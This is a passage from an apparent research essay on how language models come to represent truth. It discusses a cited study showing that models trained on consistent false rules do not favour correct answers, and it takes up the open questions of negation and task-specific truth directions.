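The small model never memorises false attributes because they are random, but real misconceptions are often consistent, so a model can learn them. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution half of the total probability assigned to it and all possible errors. In an 86-million-parameter model,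 the share was 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% when one false rule generated the errors for each type of problem. The model therefore did not favour correct solutions when the errors were consistent. Krestnikov measured outputs rather than activations, but the result suggests that a model could store a consistent falsehood as readily as a fact, in which case comparing new claims with memory would not expose it.

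### Negation and differences between tasks

The small model's data contain no negation, so, as with probes trained only on affirmative statements, they cannot show whether the model's direction also contains t_P. The model's mechanism detects whether an attribute belongs to a subject, and it would treat "Paris is not in France" as a match unless something else handled the "not". Co-occurrence favors separating truth from such matches, since reliable texts contain true negations as well as true affirmations, but the one-layer model doesn't show how a model would do this.

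The small model also does not explain why truth directions differ between tasks. A model can check a claim about a capital city against a stored attribute, but it needs other computations to check an equation it has never encountered or a count of the cities in a list. The results of these computations might lie along different directions. Tracking the reliability of texts that mix several kinds of claim could lead the model to represent those results along a shared direction as well as the domain-specific ones. Training a small transformer on several kinds of fact, with negations and the same level of reliability throughout each text, would test this.
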